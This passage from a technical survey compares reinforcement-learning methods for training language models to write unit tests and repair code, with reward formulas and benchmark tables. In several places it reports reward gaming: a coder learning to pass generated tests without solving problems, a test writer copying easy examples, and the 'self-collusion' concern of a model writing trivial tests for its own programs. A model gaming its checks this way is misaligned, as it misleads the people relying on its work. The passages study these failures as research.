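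| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, untrained | 22.9 | 39.8 | 11.0 | 4.6 | 18.8 |
| UTGen-7B | 23.1 | 38.4 | 11.0 | 4.9 | 20.6 |
| Qwen3 32B, untrained | 33.2 | 55.2 | 23.3 | 9.1 | 28.8 |
| ATGen-7B | 38.4 | 82.2 | 25.9 | 9.2 | 28.2 |
| SCALF-7B | 41.2 | 87.4 | 28.8 | 11.4 | 31.2 |

The largest difference is between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. On CodeContests+, UTGen did no better than the untrained model, while ordinary GRPO with the additive reward more than doubled the joint success rate, to 25.2%. SCALF's lead over ATGen is much smaller. On CodeContests+, SCALF succeeded on 126 of 437 programs and ATGen on 113, and some of that difference could be luck. TestCase-Eval gives stronger evidence because it has 3,341 programs, of which SCALF wrote complete failing tests for about 380 and ATGen for about 308.

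Nearly 59% of SCALF's tests on CodeContests+ are correct but expose no bug. In ATGen's experiment, the additive reward produced the opposite imbalance, with many bug-triggering inputs and many wrong expected outputs. Perhaps the bugs there were easier to trigger. The additive reward seems to push a model towards either triggering bugs or predicting correct outputs, depending on which is easier for the programs being tested.

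Gan and colleagues also tested the two parts of SCALF separately:

| Training | 3B model, joint success on CodeContests+ (%) | 7B model, joint success on CodeContests+ (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 20.1 | 25.2 |
| With step scores | 22.2 | 27.7 |
| With self-distillation | 23.1 | 28.4 |
| With both | 24.7 | 28.8 |

Most of the improvement comes from self-distillation. For the 7B model, adding step scores to it gained only two more programs out of 437, a small gain for the effort of building a process reward model. A program-by-program comparison also suggests that self-distillation works as intended. The model with self-distillation wrote a complete failing test for 30.2% of the programs where the ordinary GRPO model had produced a near miss, and lost the bug-triggering input for 13.2%. It wrote a complete failing test for only 6.9% of the programs where the GRPO model had written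 a correct test that did not expose the bug.

All of these programs are short contest solutions or exercises. On 30 bugs from real open-source Python projects, the untrained 7B model wrote a complete failing test for two, the GRPO model for six and SCALF for eight. The models rank in the same order as on the short programs, but 30 bugs are too few to say much about the size of the gain.

Gan and colleagues then gave SCALF's tests to a repair model, Qwen3 4B, which made up to three attempts to fix the program for each test. It repaired 38.4% of the CodeContests+ programs with one test and 44.2% with seven. A program counted as repaired if any attempt passed the official tests, so the model had up to 21 attempts with seven tests. A single SCALF test is a complete failing test only 28.8% of the time, so about a quarter of the repairs made with one test must have come without a complete failing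 test. The model could presumably fix some programs from the problem description alone. Extra attempts also seem to matter at least as much as extra tests, since the model repaired only 34.3% of programs with seven tests and one attempt per test.

### Correct outputs first, bugs second

Another way to deal with sparse rewards is to change the reward partway through training. *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs* does this in a method called Test Cases Scaling (TCS). In the first stage, a test earns 1 if its expected output matches the reference solution's and the test doesn't copy an example from the problem statement, whether or not it exposes a bug. The second stage uses the gated reward, so the test must also make a particular faulty program fail. A crash or a timeout counts as failing.

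The researchers switched stages when about 75% of the tests in a training batch had correct outputs. The 7-billion-parameter model reached that point after 40 training steps and the 1.5-billion-parameter model after 200. When they used the gated reward from the start, the smaller model received almost no reward for long periods.

The same model also learns to write code, and the faulty programs are its own recent wrong answers. One problem gives partial scores from a football match and asks how many times the match could have been level. For the scores 0:0, 2:2 and 3:3, the answer is four, because the match could also have been level at 1:1. The faulty program printed 5 because it counted 2:2 twice, as the end of one interval and the start of the next. During training, the model wrote this test with the correct answer. The test is small enough to check by hand and directly exposes the double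 counting.

TCS uses its tests mainly for best-of-N selection. The model writes one test for each candidate program, and every program faces all the tests. To see which part of the training mattered, the researchers trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model in four ways and measured pass@1 on TACO, a set of contest problems:

| Reinforcement learning on | A single program (%) | Best of 16, chosen by the model's own tests (%) |
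|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.6 | 5.8 |
| Writing code | 11.2 | 11.9 |
| Writing tests | 7.9 | 15.4 |
| Both (TCS) | 12.3 | 20.5 |

Training the model to write code improved its code but left its tests nearly useless for choosing among programs. Training it only to write tests nearly doubled the score when those tests were used to select programs, and also slightly improved its code. So, at least in a model this small, learning to write programs doesn't automatically teach the model to find faults in them.

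The second stage makes the tests useful. With or without it, a single program from the 7-billion-parameter model scored about 24%. The researchers also selected among 16 programs using one official test per problem, first alone and then with the model's own tests. Adding the model's tests raised the score by 0.9 points after first-stage training only, from 35.8% to 36.7%, and by 3.1 points after both stages, from 36.3% to 39.4%. Most wrong programs also pass an easy test, so a test needs more than a correct expected output to help much in choosing between programs.

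Wrong outputs do active harm, because they can take a point from a correct program and give it to a faulty one. The researchers derive a bound that shows how the two effects combine. Let $N$ be the number of candidate programs, at least one of them correct, and $K$ the number of tests. Let $\alpha$ be the probability that a test states a wrong output, and $\delta$ the probability that it is a complete failing test for whichever faulty candidate is hardest to catch. If the tests are independent and $\delta$ is larger than $\alpha$, then

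$$\Pr[\text{choosing a faulty program}] \le (N-1)\,e^{-K(\delta-\alpha)^2/2}$$

The first stage of training lowers $\alpha$ and the second raises $\delta$. But the bound is a weak guarantee. With 16 programs, 16 tests and a difference of 0.3 between $\delta$ and $\alpha$, the right-hand side is about 7, which doesn't limit a probability. Bringing it down to 5% would take about 127 tests. The tests are also unlikely to be independent, since a model that misreads a problem may repeat the mistake in every test it writes.

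A few reliable tests can be better for selecting programs than many unreliable ones. LiveCodeBench, a regularly updated set of contest problems, comes with about 2.6 public tests per problem. The untrained 7B model scored 46.0% when it selected among 32 programs using only those tests, and 43.0% when it used 32 tests of its own. After TCS training, selecting with the model's own tests raised its score from 37.0% to 48.8%, and adding the public tests raised it to 54.8%.

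TCS writes only one test per response. Its developers wanted it to write several, but they expected it to exploit the obvious rewards. For example, it could write many easy tests if rewarded for the number of correct tests, or a single safe test if rewarded for the share that were correct.

### Checking properties instead of exact outputs

All of these methods require the model to work out the correct output by reasoning, which limits them to inputs it can handle step by step. *HarnessLLM* (Liu, Ji and colleagues, 2025) instead has the model write a small testing program, called a harness. One part generates inputs, often at random. Another part, a function named `check_output`, accepts or rejects what the tested program returns.

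A test can compare a program's output with a fixed answer, as an ordinary unit test does, or with the output of a slow but simple solution that the model also writes. It can also check a property that any correct output must have. For a function that sorts a list, the test might confirm that the output is in order and contains the same numbers as the input. This check works on a list of any length, and the model never has to sort the list itself. Property checks could also cover tasks with several right answers.

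Liu and colleagues first fine-tuned Qwen3 4B on 15,619 harnesses written by Qwen3 32B, keeping only harnesses that accepted the reference solution and rejected the faulty program. They then trained it with GRPO on 12,043 faulty programs. A harness earns a reward of 1 if it accepts the reference solution and rejects the faulty program, 0.1 if it doesn't but at least one of its inputs makes the two programs give different outputs, and 0 otherwise. Every input must also run without errors on the reference solution.

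This is a gated reward with a little partial credit for near misses. Applied to the eight palindrome tests, it would give the complete failing test a GRPO score of +2.63, the near miss −0.11 and the other six −0.42. The model would still learn to avoid near misses, but less strongly than it avoids harmless inputs. In a group without a complete success, the near miss would be the best test, and dividing by the standard deviation would raise its score to +2.65. The partial credit therefore mainly affects training on programs for which the model can't yet write a complete failing test.

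For comparison, Liu and colleagues trained the same model in the same way to write inputs with exact expected outputs. The table shows the share of responses that exposed the bug while accepting the reference solution. For harnesses, it also shows the share with at least one input that triggered the bug and the share that wrongly rejected the reference solution.

| Faulty programs | Exact outputs, bug exposed (%) | Harness, bug exposed (%) | Harness, bug-triggering input (%) | Harness, correct program rejected (%) |
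|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP+Fix (Hard) | 72.7 | 74.1 | 84.4 | 13.0 |
| LiveCodeBench, by a 1.5B model | 65.1 | 69.9 | 79.1 | 9.5 |
| Codeforces, by a 1.5B model | 72.2 | 74.4 | 91.8 | 19.1 |
| LiveCodeBench, by Qwen3 14B | 33.3 | 37.2 | 51.1 | 17.7 |
| Codeforces, by Qwen3 14B | 32.4 | 37.9 | 67.3 | 26.8 |

(The MBPP figures are not comparable with SCALF's, because Liu and colleagues rewrote the vaguer task descriptions first and allowed several inputs per response.)

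Harnesses did better on every set, though each set has only 76 to 141 programs. Their lead was generally larger on the last two sets, whose faulty programs came from a stronger model that was not used in the training. But both kinds of test did far worse on that model's mistakes, and a reviewer of advanced models would face mistakes at least as subtle.

The advantage of harnesses grows with the number of inputs. Each additional exact-output test is another chance to state a wrong output. If each output is right 90% of the time, all 20 will be right only about 12% of the time. On Qwen3 14B's LiveCodeBench programs, going from one exact-output test to 20 cut the share of bugs exposed from 33.9% to 18.3%, because 72% of the larger sets wrongly rejected the reference solution. A harness can run its input generator 20 times and reuse the same check, which raised the share of bugs it exposed from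 37.1% to 42.5% with hardly any more false alarms.

Liu and colleagues also used the harnesses for best-of-N selection on 341 LiveCodeBench problems, with eight programs per problem:

| Model that wrote the programs | A single program (%) | Best of 8, exact outputs (%) | Best of 8, harnesses (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 52.6 | 60.1 | 60.7 |
| Qwen3 14B | 60.2 | 65.4 | 66.6 |
| Qwen3 32B | 63.5 | 67.5 | 69.5 |

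The test generator has only 4 billion parameters, but its harnesses raised the score of a coder eight times its size by six points. This is encouraging for using weaker models to check stronger ones. However, the coder had already written the correct programs, and the small model only had to help pick them out.

### What a property check lets through

A harness can find an input that breaks the program and still fail to report the bug. On Qwen3 14B's Codeforces programs, 67.3% of the harnesses had a bug-triggering input, but only 37.9% exposed the bug while accepting the reference solution. False alarms could account for most of the gap, since more than a quarter of the harnesses rejected a correct program. On hard problems, the model also went back to hard-coding expected outputs more often, presumably because it couldn't write a reliable solution to compare against.

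The opposite error is a check that accepts wrong outputs. In the palindrome task, a check might confirm that the output is a palindrome and is larger than the input. Every correct output meets both conditions, but so does 141 when the input is 123, even though the correct answer is 131. To catch that mistake, the check would also have to confirm that no palindrome lies between the input and the output.

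One of the trained model's own harnesses has a gap of this kind. The task is to find the largest sum of any run of consecutive elements in a list, provided that no number in the run repeats. The harness generates only lists of negative numbers, for which the answer is the largest number, and checks for that answer. This is a reasonable way to expose a program that mishandles negative numbers. But the harness accepts any output for a list that contains a zero or a positive number, so a program that passes could be wrong on all such lists.

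Models without special training often write weak checks too. *Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing* (2026), a survey, cites experiments in which many of the properties that models wrote were either trivial, such as confirming that a function returns the right type of value, or not true of correct programs. HarnessLLM's reward discourages both, because a trivial check exposes no bugs and a false one rejects the reference solution. But a harness gets the full reward once it catches the single faulty program it is run on, so the model has little reason to make the check more thorough.

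## Training the test generator and the coder against each other

Under GRPO, a test generator learns nothing from a faulty program when its attempts to write a test for that program all succeed or all fail. A generator trained on a fixed set of bugs can therefore improve until it stops learning from them, and it never has to find a bug subtler than the hardest one in the set. *ATGen* calls this limit a "fixed-difficulty ceiling".

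The remedy is a steady supply of bugs that the current tests miss. A coder that is still learning can provide them, since its mistakes should become subtler as it improves. The coder may benefit too, because better tests give it a more accurate reward.

### Replacing bugs that have become too easy

To find harder bugs, ATGen first has the test generator read a problem and a faulty program and write a test. GPT-4o-mini, which sees only the problem, then writes several new solutions, and ATGen searches them for a replacement program that passes the new test but fails the problem's human-written tests. For example, if the test generator has learned to write "123 gives 131" for the palindrome task, the replacement might handle 123 correctly but fail on 999, for which the answer is 1001.

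With $b$ for triggering the bug and $c$ for a correct output, as before, the test generator's reward is

$$R = c + b\,c + f$$

where $f$ is 1 if the response follows the required format. A correct output earns a point, and exposing the bug earns another, but only when the output is correct. GPT-4o-mini receives no reward and doesn't change during training, so only the test generator learns.

The training set has 16,822 faulty programs that GPT-4o-mini wrote for problems from Codeforces and APPS, a large collection of programming problems. Another 911 programs are for testing. ATGen has two schedules for replacing faulty programs. The adaptive one looks for a replacement only when the test generator can already expose the original bug, while the unconditional one tries to replace every program.

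| Model | Training | Output accuracy (%) | Joint success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | none | 14.1 | 6.6 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | fixed bugs | 67.0 | 30.0 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | adaptive replacement | 70.4 | 31.0 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | unconditional replacement | 68.9 | 32.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | none | 26.6 | 14.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | fixed bugs | 71.6 | 34.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | adaptive replacement | 74.4 | 37.0 |
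| Qwen2.5 7B | unconditional replacement | 75.0 | 34.6 |

ATGen's own results give only weak support to the idea that training on a fixed set of bugs limits how much the model can improve. Most of the improvement comes from reinforcement learning on the fixed bugs, which raised the 7B model's joint success rate by almost 20 points. Replacing the bugs added at most three more points, or about 27 programs out of 911. If the fixed bugs had been holding the model back, the extra gain should have been largest on the hardest third of the programs, but it was 2.6 points there and 3.3 on the easiest third. In a matched comparison, replacement raised the 7B model's bug-triggering rate by only about one point and its output accuracy by 2.5. SCALF, which trains on a fixed set of bugs, also did better than ATGen when both learned from the same programs.

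One reason may be that GPT-4o-mini soon runs out of harder mistakes. With up to 10 attempts per program, ATGen found a suitable replacement 17.1% of the time. Allowing up to 20 attempts raised this to 23.0%, but allowing up to 30 raised it only to 23.7%.

Asking GPT-4o-mini to plant a subtle bug would be cheaper than sampling until one turns up. *ATGen* tried this with the 7B model, and the joint success rate fell to 32.7% with adaptive replacement and 30.7% with unconditional replacement. Both are lower than the 34.0% reached when the original bugs were never replaced.

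The trained model's tests are useful for best-of-N selection. On APPS, choosing programs with ten ATGen tests gave a pass@1 of 35.0%, compared with 30.7% for UTGen's tests and 38.3% for tests by human experts. More than ten tests brought no further gain, perhaps because the model is rewarded for a single good test and not for making its tests differ. A separate coder, Qwen2.5 3B, solved more problems on both APPS and Codeforces when its training reward came from ATGen's tests than when it came from UTGen's.

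### Training both models

*Learning to Generate Unit test via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Hwang and Lee, 2025) trains both the test generator and the coder. Its method, UTRL, starts with two copies of Qwen3 4B and trains them in turn. The test generator receives only the problem statement and writes a whole set of tests, meant to catch as many of the coder's mistakes as possible. Training requires a reference solution for each problem but no existing tests.

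Let $T$ be a generated set of tests and $V$ the valid ones, meaning those the reference solution passes. Let $G$ be the set of programs the coder has written for the problem, eight in these experiments. The test generator's reward has two parts:

$$R_{\text{disc}} = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g \in G} \mathbb{1}[\,g \text{ fails at least one test in } V\,] \qquad R_{\text{valid}} = \frac{|V|}{\max(|T|,\,12)}$$

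$$R_{\text{test}} = 0.85\,R_{\text{disc}} + 0.15\,R_{\text{valid}}$$

The coder's reward for a program $g$ is the share of valid tests it passes:

$$R_{\text{code}}(g) = \frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{t \in V} \mathbb{1}[\,g \text{ passes } t\,]$$

Suppose the test generator writes five tests, three of them valid, and four of six programs fail at least one of the valid tests. Then $R_{\text{disc}}$ is 4/6, $R_{\text{valid}}$ is 3/12, and the total reward is about 0.60. The generator gets no credit for rejecting programs with invalid tests, and those tests don't affect the coder's reward.

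The 12 in the denominator keeps the model from writing only a few safe tests. When Lee and colleagues rewarded the plain share of valid tests, the model ended up copying the two or three examples in the problem statement. TCS, the two-stage method, had avoided training on sets of tests to prevent exactly this. After 50 training steps, the model trained on the weighted mixture of both rewards was best for selecting programs. A model rewarded only for validity wrote the highest share of valid tests (64%), and one rewarded only for catching incorrect programs wrote the lowest (50%).

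Lee and colleagues trained on 15,249 problems from TACO and tested on 945 others, which have about 202 official tests each. The table shows how often using each model's tests to choose among 32 programs yielded a correct one. A single program was correct about 8% of the time for Qwen3 8B and 11% for Qwen3 14B.

| Source of the tests | Programs by Qwen3 8B, best of 32 (%) | Programs by Qwen3 14B, best of 32 (%) |
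|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, untrained | 9.8 | 13.4 |
| Qwen3 4B, fine-tuned on official tests | 11.7 | 14.0 |
| GPT-4o | 10.9 | 11.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 13.3 | 15.1 |
| Qwen3 4B, UTRL | 14.9 | 17.3 |
| Qwen3 14B, UTRL | 15.0 | 17.7 |
| Official tests | 20.3 | 24.2 |

The small UTRL model's tests achieved about half the improvement possible with the official tests, and were better than those of GPT-4.1, a leading general model in early 2025. Supervised fine-tuning on the official tests helped much less, even though those tests are better than any the model wrote.

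The coder also did well when trained on UTRL's tests. Its pass@1 was 15.3%, close to the 15.9% it reached when official tests supplied the reward. With GPT-4o's tests as the reward, it stayed below 12%. This is the best evidence in UTRL that generated tests can replace human-written ones, although UTRL still needed a reference solution to filter out invalid tests.

### How much the contest adds

In the first round, the test generator trained against the original coder and stopped improving after about 50 steps. Lee and colleagues then trained the coder for 330 steps, and the share of its programs that the tests caught fell from 62.6% to 37.5%. A second round of test training raised the share to 44.7%, and the resulting tests were better for selecting programs from four different coders. A third round brought no notable improvement.

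The fall to 37.5% also means that the generated tests were missing more of the faulty programs. About 85% of the trained coder's programs were still wrong by the official tests, and the generated tests caught fewer than half of these, compared with roughly two thirds before. The coder had presumably learned, in part, to pass the tests without solving the problem. This is useful in this method because the test generator needs such programs to train on, but it would be a fault in a coder meant for use.

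It is hard to tell how much the improving coder contributed to UTRL's results. The second round used more than three times as many steps as the first and a higher learning rate, so comparing the rounds doesn't isolate the coder's effect. The 14B test generator trained for only one round, against a coder that had not yet changed, yet its tests were slightly better for selection than the 4B model's. Rewarding a set of tests for catching a coder's real mistakes clearly works, but the evidence that the coder has to improve at the same time is weaker.

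### One model in both roles

In *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) use a single model as both coder and test generator. Their method, CURE, needs official tests for each training problem but no reference solution. For each problem, the model writes 16 programs and, from the problem text alone, 16 tests. Each program runs on all the generated and official tests. Programs that pass all the official tests count as correct.

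A program's reward is the number of official tests it passes. For a generated test $u$, the reward is

$$R(u) = \begin{cases} \text{number of wrong programs that fail } u & \text{if every correct program passes } u \\ -(\text{number of wrong programs that pass } u) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose 4 of the 16 programs are correct and 12 are wrong. A test that the 4 correct programs pass and 9 of the wrong ones fail gets a reward of 9. An easy test that every program passes gets 0. A test that the correct programs fail but 2 wrong ones pass gets −2. A test that every program fails also gets 0. This makes sense for best-of-N selection, because such a test takes a point from every candidate and leaves the ranking unchanged.

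The reward comes from an analysis of when selection works. Let $p_u$ be the probability that a generated test is correct, $p_{01}$ the probability that a wrong program passes a correct test, and $p_{00}$ the probability that a wrong program passes an incorrect one. Define

$$\mu = p_u(1 - p_{01}) - (1 - p_u)\,p_{00}$$

The first term is the chance that a correct program passes a test and a wrong one fails it, and the second is the chance of the reverse. As in the analysis of TCS, if the difference is positive, a correct program almost certainly outscores a wrong one, given enough independent tests. CURE's reward estimates $\mu$ from the table of results. A simpler reward, 1 if all the correct programs pass and 0 otherwise, was worse at controlling errors. Wrong programs passed 42.2% of correct tests and 14.7% of incorrect ones under the simpler reward, compared with 36.5% and 9.1% under CURE's.

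This method can't determine whether a test is valid when none of the 16 programs is correct, as can happen on hard problems. Wang, Yang and colleagues trained on 4,500 of the easier CodeContests problems, where this should happen less often.

The results on LiveCodeBench, where the model chose among 16 of its own programs with 16 of its own tests, were:

| Model | Output accuracy (%), before → after | Single program (%), before → after | Best of 16 (%), before → after |
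|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 28.6 → 57.7 | 26.9 → 31.2 | 32.6 → 42.7 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 35.7 → 81.4 | 33.5 → 40.5 | 45.1 → 50.5 |
| Qwen3 4B | 50.9 → 86.8 | 74.5 → 74.9 | 80.0 → 80.6 |

The two older models improved a great deal. Qwen3 4B, which reasons at length before answering, also became far more accurate at predicting outputs, but its selections hardly improved, with its best-of-16 score rising by an average of 1.8 points across five benchmarks. Many of the newly accurate tests may have been too easy to separate its better programs from its worse ones.

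The trained 4B model's tests also helped other coders. GPT-4o-mini's best-of-16 score rose by an average of 5.5 points when the small model wrote the tests instead of GPT-4o-mini. For GPT-4.1-mini, a stronger coder, the gain was 1.8 points. When used as a reward for training Qwen2.5 14B, the small model's tests worked about as well as official tests.

UTRL did better than CURE in a direct comparison. Lee and colleagues followed CURE's set-up and used UTRL to train Qwen2.5 7B on 4,500 CodeContests problems. The trained model's tests raised best-of-32 accuracy on Qwen3 8B's programs to 14.1%, compared with 9.7% for CURE's. However, this version of UTRL had only one round, so its coder was never trained. UTRL's advantage must come from something else, perhaps from writing the tests as a set. CURE writes each test separately, and 16 attempts at the same problem can easily produce the same obvious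 test several times.

*ACE* (2026) also has a single model alternate between the two roles, but it relies less on official answers. It judges test inputs by how the model's own programs behave on them, and drops any test that every program fails, because the inputs of such tests usually turned out to be invalid.

### Whether a shared model would cheat

Neither UTRL nor CURE shows the test generator the program it is supposed to break, which makes it hard to write a test for a particular mistake. *Code-A1* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) argues that showing the program is unsafe when one model writes both the program and the tests, because the model could write trivial tests and collect the coder's reward for passing them. The paper calls this self-collusion. It uses two separate models with opposing rewards, so the test generator gains nothing when the coder does well and can safely read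 the coder's programs.

In Code-A1, the coder writes eight programs for each problem. The test generator reads each program and writes eight sets of five tests. Code-A1 checks the tests against a reference solution and corrects any wrong expected outputs before the coder is tested. It also keeps a "Mistake Book", a list of the tests the coder has failed on each problem. The coder must still pass these tests, and a test leaves the list once the coder has mastered it.

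Let $P_{\text{old}}$ be the share of tests from the Mistake Book that a program passes, $P_{\text{new}}$ the share of new tests it passes, and $v$ the share of new tests that were valid as the model wrote them. When the list isn't empty, the rewards are

$$R_{\text{code}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(P_{\text{old}} + P_{\text{new}}) \qquad R_{\text{test}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,v + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot\tfrac{1}{2}(P_{\text{old}} - P_{\text{new}} + 1)$$

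If a program passes 80% of the old tests and 40% of the five new ones, the coder's reward is 0.6. If four of those new tests are valid, the test generator's reward is 0.75. Its reward is highest when its new tests are valid and harder than the old ones.

A test generator that reads the coder's program can find bugs that human-written tests miss. In a problem called "threeSum", the task is to list every set of three numbers from an array that adds up to a target, without repeats. The coder's program passed all the human-written tests but could list the same three numbers more than once when the array contained duplicates. After training, the test generator wrote inputs that expose this mistake, such as the array −2, 1, 1, 1, 1 with a target of 0.

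Wang, Yan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder models of three sizes on 9,688 difficult problems. The table shows the coder's average score on HumanEval+, MBPP+ and BigCodeBench, a set of tasks that use common Python libraries. The "shared model" column gives the scores when a single model played both roles and wrote its tests from the problem text alone.

| Size | Untrained (%) | Official tests as reward (%) | Shared model (%) | Code-A1 (%) |
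|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 51.2 | 56.2 | 55.9 | 57.0 |
| 3B | 60.8 | 65.1 | 64.7 | 66.2 |
| 7B | 68.4 | 70.4 | 70.4 | 70.7 |

Code-A1 came first at every size, but its lead over the shared model was only 0.3 points at 7B, and it trains two models instead of one. Its 7B test generator scored 19.7 and the shared model 19.5 on a measure that multiplies the share of valid tests by the share of deliberately altered programs the tests catch.

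These results don't show that collusion happens. The shared model never saw its own programs, so it had no opportunity to write trivial tests to suit them. Adding an experiment in which Code-A1's separate test generator also works without seeing the program gives three of the four possible combinations for the 1.5B model:

| | Test generator sees the program | Test generator sees only the problem |
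|---|---|---|
| Two models | 57.0% | 55.0% |
| One shared model | not tested | 55.9% |

Seeing the program improved results by two points. Separating the models didn't help by itself, since two models that couldn't see the program did slightly worse than one shared model. It is still unknown whether a shared model that sees its programs would cheat, or would do as well as Code-A1.

Collusion may not be inevitable. If the two roles keep separate rewards, the coder's reward isn't applied to the response that contains the test. GRPO scores each test relative to other tests for the same program, so a trivial test then scores lower than a harder one, even when the same model wrote the program. In CURE, the coder's reward comes from official tests, so easy generated tests couldn't raise it. TCS trains one model to write tests for its own wrong programs, and its tests became better at distinguishing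 between programs. Collusion would be a more serious danger in a system that adds the two rewards together or has no outside check on what counts as a correct program.

Another experiment with the 1.5B model suggests that good tests matter more than having the test generator and coder compete during training. Wang, Yan and colleagues used the trained test generator to write a fixed set of tests, then trained a new coder on that set in the ordinary way. It scored 56.8%, almost the same as the 57.0% from training the two models against each other and slightly better than the 56.2% from human-written tests.

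### Harder tests for a fixed set of programs

Tests can be made harder without training a test generator. *EvolveCoder* (Ruan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) improved the tests for about 20,000 Python problems over three rounds, using a fixed pool of 64 programs per problem from eight open models. In each round, a language model receives a few of these programs and their results on the current tests. It first writes tests for corner cases that the current tests miss. Then, for programs that behave alike, it writes tests that some pass and others fail.

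The average number of tests per problem rose from 10.8 to 35.0, and measured pass@1 for the pool of programs fell from 43.8% to 31.2%. The programs were the same throughout, so the score fell because many programs that had passed the earlier tests failed at least one of the new ones.

Some of those failures could be due to incorrect tests. A program has to pass every test to count as correct, so adding tests can only lower its chances, and Ruan and colleagues say they can't guarantee that the tests are right. If 1% of the tests had wrong expected outputs, independently of one another, about 10% of problems would have at least one bad test at 10.8 tests per problem, and about 30% would at 35 tests per problem. Correct programs for those problems would count as wrong.

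To limit this, Ruan and colleagues remove any test that fewer than 10% of the programs pass, assuming such a test is probably wrong. This should catch many bad outputs, but it may also discard some of the best tests, since only a handful of the 64 programs might handle a very subtle corner case correctly.

Training results give indirect evidence that most of the new tests are sound. Qwen3 4B averaged 44.8% on a group of coding benchmarks before training, 46.6% after reinforcement learning on the original tests, and 49.0% after reinforcement learning on the third round's tests. If the stricter tests had mainly rejected correct programs, training on them would probably have made the coder worse. The fall in pass@1 therefore likely reflects many real bugs, but we can't tell from it how many.

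### When the bugs stop looking real

In UTRL, CURE and Code-A1, the coder is always trained to write correct programs, so its bugs are real mistakes. *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair* (Choi, Kaya and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when a model is rewarded for creating bugs. The same model, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, writes the bugs and tries to repair them. To write a bug, it edits a correct program so that the program fails existing tests. To repair one, it is given the faulty program and the test results.

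The repair model earns 1 if its program passes all the tests. To score a bug, the repair model makes four attempts to fix it:

$$R_{\text{bug}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if one, two or three of the four repairs succeed} \\ -0.2 & \text{if none or all of them succeed} \\ -1 & \text{if the edited program isn't a valid bug} \end{cases}$$

This keeps the bugs at a difficulty the repair model can learn from. But the reward does not require the bugs to resemble mistakes that a person or a coding model would make.

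To measure the effect, Choi and colleagues built BugSourceBench from BigCodeBench. Its main test set has 127 tasks, each with four faulty programs from different sources. People made one by putting small mistakes into a correct solution, and another by editing a wrong solution from GPT-5 mini. The other two are failed attempts at the task by Qwen2.5-Coder 7B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. All four programs share the same task and tests, so any difference in repair rates comes from the bugs.

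The benchmark also measures how much test results help with repair. GPT-5.2 fixed 17.3% of the gpt-oss-20b programs without test results and 50.4% with them. It fixed 67.7% of the mistakes that people had put into correct solutions, with or without test results.

During self-play, the model kept getting better at repairing its own bugs, but its repair rate on BugSourceBench rose at first and then fell, most sharply on the two sets that people had worked on. Choi and colleagues attribute this to drift towards bugs that are difficult but unrealistic. The planted bugs in ATGen's experiment had a similar weakness, although the model that planted them wasn't learning.

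Their solution, Anchored Self-Play, uses 900 reference bugs from the same four sources, taken from the training tasks. The repair model practises on these bugs as well as on generated ones. The same bugs also guide the bug writer, which earns a small bonus when its edit resembles the reference edits more than its recent edits have:

$$R = R_{\text{bug}} + \lambda \,\mathrm{clip}(s - B)$$

Here $s$ measures how similar an edit is to its five nearest reference edits, $B$ is a running average of that similarity, $\lambda$ sets the size of the bonus, and "clip" keeps the difference within fixed limits.

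| Source of the bugs | No training (%) | Only the repair model trained (%) | Plain self-play (%) | Anchored Self-Play (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human bugs in correct code | 58.3 | 58.3 | 63.7 | 65.0 |
| Human-edited model code | 30.8 | 30.7 | 31.5 | 37.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B mistakes | 7.1 | 10.2 | 8.7 | 21.3 |
| gpt-oss-20b mistakes | 7.0 | 12.6 | 12.6 | 21.3 |
| Average | 25.8 | 27.9 | 29.1 | 36.1 |

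Anchoring raised the average by 7.0 points over plain self-play. Most of this gain required both adding reference bugs to the repair training, which gave 29.5% on its own, and the similarity bonus, which gave 30.9% on its own. Even 50 reference bugs helped.

Drift looks milder in the table than in the training curves. After plain self-play, the model still scored higher on human bugs than the untrained model, so the later decline had cancelled only part of an earlier gain. Anchoring added just 1.3 points on those bugs, or about two programs. Most of its benefit was on mistakes from the two coding models, which plain self-play had barely taught the model to fix.

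The reference bugs also came from the same sources as the test bugs, so the benchmark favors anchoring. On DebugBench, a separate collection of 1,340 faulty Python programs, the anchored model fixed 60.3%, compared with 58.7% after plain self-play and 55.0% without training. Training on DebugBench's own bugs raised the share to 66.3%. A reference set seems to work best when it resembles the bugs the model will meet in use, but those can be hard to collect when the coder that will write them doesn't exist yet.

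Giving the bug writer and the repair model separate weights doesn't prevent the drift. When Choi and colleagues tested this, plain self-play averaged 19.6% with separate models and 20.9% with a shared one. Both figures are well below the 29.1% in the main results, perhaps because they come from later in training. With anchoring, separate models reached 34.8% and a shared one 35.5%.

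## Repairing a program from a generated test

The repair model in Anchored Self-Play used tests that came with each task. Many programs have no such tests, so a repair model has to rely on tests that a model wrote. If a generated test's input doesn't trigger the bug, the program passes and the repair model may stop without fixing the bug. If the test's expected output is wrong, the program can fail on an input it handles correctly, and the repair model may break working code to satisfy the test.

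Both problems can occur with the faulty palindrome function, which is right for multiples of 10 and wrong for other inputs. If the only test were "120 gives 121", the function would pass and be judged correct. If the test were "120 gives 122", the repair model would have to change an answer that was already right.

### Voting on the expected output

Prasad and colleagues built UTDebug to handle both kinds of bad test. Once the test generator has chosen an input, UTDebug prompts the model eight separate times to work out the correct output and takes the most common answer. If no answer gets at least half the votes, it drops the input and tries another. It stops when it has three tests, or after nine inputs.

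How much the vote helps depends on whether the wrong answers agree with each other. The worst case is that they all do. Suppose each prediction is right with probability $p$, independently of the others, and UTDebug kept only answers with five or more of the eight votes. The probability of a correct majority is

$$\Pr[\text{at least 5 right}] = \sum_{j=5}^{8} \binom{8}{j} p^j (1-p)^{8-j}$$

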